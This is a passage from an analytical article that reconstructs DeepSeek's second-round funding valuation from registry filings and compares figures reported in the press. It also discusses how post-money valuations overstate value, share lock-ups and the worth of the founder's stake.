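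Monolith's fund is a blind pool, so much of its 7.52 billion could have gone to other investments. But according to Ifeng Tech, the securities firm preparing DeepSeek's listing asked some funds set up only to invest in DeepSeek to register as blind pools instead, because regulators might otherwise count the investors behind them as shareholders and find more than 200. If Monolith's fund was one of these, raised mainly for DeepSeek, it is easy to believe that it paid 7.5 billion of its 7.52 billion.

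The size of Shixiang's fund sets a looser limit on the price. The fund raised 3.65 billion yuan, according to 动察Beating, which cites an announcement by Perfect World. That is enough to cover the calculated payment of 3.5 billion yuan, but it would also cover the payment at any price up to about 31,700 yuan.

### The valuations in the press

Most outlets reported a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, which is 10 billion more than the register and Tencent's payment imply. The 615.5 billion figure first appeared on 30 October, so it can't have come from the November filing.

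| Outlet | Valuation | Source it gives |
|---|---|---|
| JRJ, reprinting IT Home, 30 October | Above 615.5 billion yuan | The Information |
| TMTPost, 30 October | 615.5 billion yuan | Foreign media |
| Chao News, 19 November | 615.5 billion yuan | Media reports of 30 October |
| National Business Daily, 19 November | None | None |
| Yicai Global, 20 November | About 615.5 billion yuan | None |
| IT Home, 20 November | About 615.5 billion yuan | Securities Times, citing people who knew about the deal |
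| Hong Kong Economic Journal, November | 607.8 billion yuan | Market sources |

None of these outlets shows a calculation. Chao News openly repeats the October reports, and Yicai Global probably does too, since its figure is identical and it relies on "earlier reports" for the amount raised. IT Home's source may be independent if the people who spoke to Securities Times supplied the valuation, but the newspaper could also have added a number already in circulation.

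The research company Sacra cites another figure, from the startup database Crunchbase, of $15.9 billion raised at a valuation of $90 billion. At the exchange rate Yicai Global used, 605.5 billion yuan is $90.2 billion and 615.5 billion is $91.7 billion. The first is closer, but $90 billion is too round a number to show which valuation is correct.

The Hong Kong Economic Journal's figure of 607.8 billion yuan looks like the result of a calculation. Dividing Tencent's 10 billion by its 9.5653% share of the partnership gives 104.54 billion for the whole partnership, which holds 17.265% of DeepSeek. Dividing 104.54 billion by 17.265% gives 605.5 billion, but dividing it by 17.2%, the same percentage truncated instead of rounded to 17.3%, gives the published 607.8 billion. No source confirms this reconstruction, but if it is right, the journal's market sources used the same method as above and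 lost accuracy in the last step.

Another easy mistake gives 611 billion yuan. It comes from dividing the whole 105.5 billion by Hangzhou Chengyan's 17.265%, which leaves out the national AI fund's part of the new capital. The right divisor is 17.43%. (Dividing by 21.1%, the growth in registered capital, gives 500 billion, which is the pre-money valuation.)

### Where 615.5 billion might come from

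The simplest explanation is a pre-money valuation of 510 billion yuan, because adding 105.5 billion gives exactly 615.5 billion. That would be consistent with reports of "about 500 billion".

The register is inconsistent with a valuation of 510 billion yuan, at least for the capital that DeepSeek has actually issued. At that valuation, each yuan of old capital would have been worth 31,008 yuan. Tencent's 10 billion yuan would have bought about 322,500 yuan of capital rather than 328,949, and the whole increase would have cost 107.6 billion yuan. The Monolith fund would have needed 7.65 billion yuan, more than it had raised.

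Zhidx's figure of 1 billion yuan for the national AI fund is almost certainly rounded up from 0.98 billion, since Zhidx gives the same figure for the first round, when the fund paid about 0.98 billion. The figure is therefore weak evidence for a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, although dividing it by 32,237 implies 510.2 billion.

Unissued employee shares could explain the difference between the two valuations. Companies often set aside shares for staff, and some valuations count them before anyone receives them. These shares would not appear in the register, so a valuation that included them would be higher than one based on registered capital, even at the same price per yuan of capital. To add 10 billion yuan to the valuation at 30,400 yuan per yuan of capital, DeepSeek would have had to reserve about 328,950 yuan of capital, or 2% of the old total.

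动察Beating reports a larger employee pool, a 5% option pool that DeepSeek created in the first round. It says the pool was worth about 17.5 billion yuan at that round's price and raised the pre-money valuation from 350 billion to 367.5 billion. A pool of that size would be worth about 25 billion at the second-round price and would bring the post-money valuation to 630.5 billion. But the pool may be part of Ningbo Cheng'en's existing stake, in which case the registered capital already includes it and nothing should be added to the valuation.

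动察Beating's first-round figures also need some caution. Korrun's filing implies that the valuation of about 350 billion yuan already included the outside investors' money. Ifeng Tech repeats a post-money valuation of nearly 400 billion for that round, which is roughly 350 billion plus the 51 billion raised. If the figure was calculated that way, it counts the outside investors' money twice.

The third possibility is a copying error. Chinese reports would write the two valuations as 6055 and 6155, in units of 100 million yuan, which differ by one digit. A mistake in the original report or an early translation could have spread to all the others. A translator is less likely to have produced the number by converting a round dollar valuation. At the exchange rate in IT Home's October article, 615.5 billion yuan is $92.2 billion, and $92 billion would have become about 614.3 billion yuan.

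IT Home's November article is a problem for the copying theory. If Securities Times' sources really gave 615.5 billion yuan from their own knowledge, people involved in the deal were using that figure, and a reserve of employee shares becomes the better explanation. Neither the register nor the press reports establish which explanation is right. For the capital DeepSeek has issued, 605.5 billion yuan fits the evidence, and the disputed 10 billion is less than 2% of that figure.

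### What a post-money valuation measures

A larger uncertainty affects all of these figures because they value every share in the company at the price the newest investors paid. That is reasonable if all the shares carry the same rights, but if the new shares come with extra protection, part of their price pays for that protection and the older shares are worth less than the new ones.

Suppose an investor pays 1,000 yuan for 20% of a company, which makes the post-money valuation 5,000 yuan, and the contract entitles the investor to get the 1,000 yuan back before anyone else is paid if the company is sold. The company later sells for 2,000 yuan. An ordinary 20% stake would receive 400 yuan, but this investor receives 1,000, and the owners of the other 80% share the remaining 1,000. The valuation of 5,000 yuan assumed that every share was worth the same, but the investor's shares were worth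 more because they came with the right to be paid first.

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, two finance professors, measured this effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They studied 135 US "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and took the terms of each class of shares from the companies' legal filings. Their model simulates what a company might be worth when it is sold, listed or wound up, and divides the proceeds among the share classes as the contracts require. They then calculated the company value at which the newest shares would be worth what the investors had paid for them.

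On average, the reported valuations were 48% above the model's values, and for 14 companies they were more than double. Common shares, which founders and employees usually hold, were overvalued by 56%. After the adjustment, 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion. The main cause was the protection companies gave recent investors. 30% of the companies put these investors ahead of all other shareholders, 24% let them block a listing at a low price, and 15% guaranteed them a return if the company went public.

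One of the study's examples is the payment company Square, which sold shares for $15.46 each in 2014 and promised those investors extra shares if it went public at less than $18.56 a share. It went public a year later at $9 a share, so those investors received additional shares, which reduced the other owners' stakes.

It would be wrong to use the study's 48% average to reduce DeepSeek's valuation from 605.5 billion yuan to about 409 billion. That average reflects the terms of American preferred shares, and DeepSeek's investment agreements are not public. The terms reported in the press, such as the lack of votes and the first-round lock-up that The Standard's *Chinas DeepSeek closes over US7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* describes, would also make investors' shares less valuable, while the American terms make them more valuable.

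If the outside investors received no other protection in return, the price they paid would understate the value of Liang's controlling shares, and the post-money valuation could be too low. But an unpublished right to sell the stake back to the company, or to be paid first if the company is sold, would push the valuation up. It is impossible to tell which effect is larger without the contracts.

The national AI fund reportedly has voting rights, yet its calculated price is the same as for the partners of Hangzhou Chengyan. DeepSeek evidently did not charge extra for those rights, which may mean only that votes attached to 0.39% of a company are worth very little.

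Investors also cannot easily test the price by selling. 动察Beating points out that under Chinese securities rules, anyone who becomes a shareholder in the 12 months before a company applies to list must hold the shares for 36 months. If DeepSeek applies at the end of 2026, second-round investors could not sell until 2029. Zhidx reports that a listing before 2031 would end the first-round investors' lock-up, so they might be able to sell before then.

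Prices can change a lot in that time. Shares in Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer listed in Hong Kong, fell 84%, from a peak of HK$2,980 in June 2026 to HK$484.80 on 20 October.

DeepSeek's valuation of 605.5 billion yuan also includes cash from both funding rounds. It counts the 105.5 billion from the second round, which the register does not show to be fully paid, and whatever remains of the 51 billion from the first. TMTPost reports that DeepSeek spent 11 billion on AI infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026. The valuation is about 90 times DeepSeek's annualised revenue of $1 billion, so most of it reflects expected growth.

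The value of the founder's shares is even more theoretical. At the second-round price, Liang's estimated 67.42% of DeepSeek would be worth about 408 billion yuan. The Hurun Research Institute, which publishes an annual list of China's richest people, put Liang's fortune at 280 billion yuan in late October, according to Chao News. That is close to the 286 billion yuan that Liang's stake was worth at the first-round price, so Hurun may not have taken the second round into account, or it may have discounted shares that Liang could not sell without giving up control.
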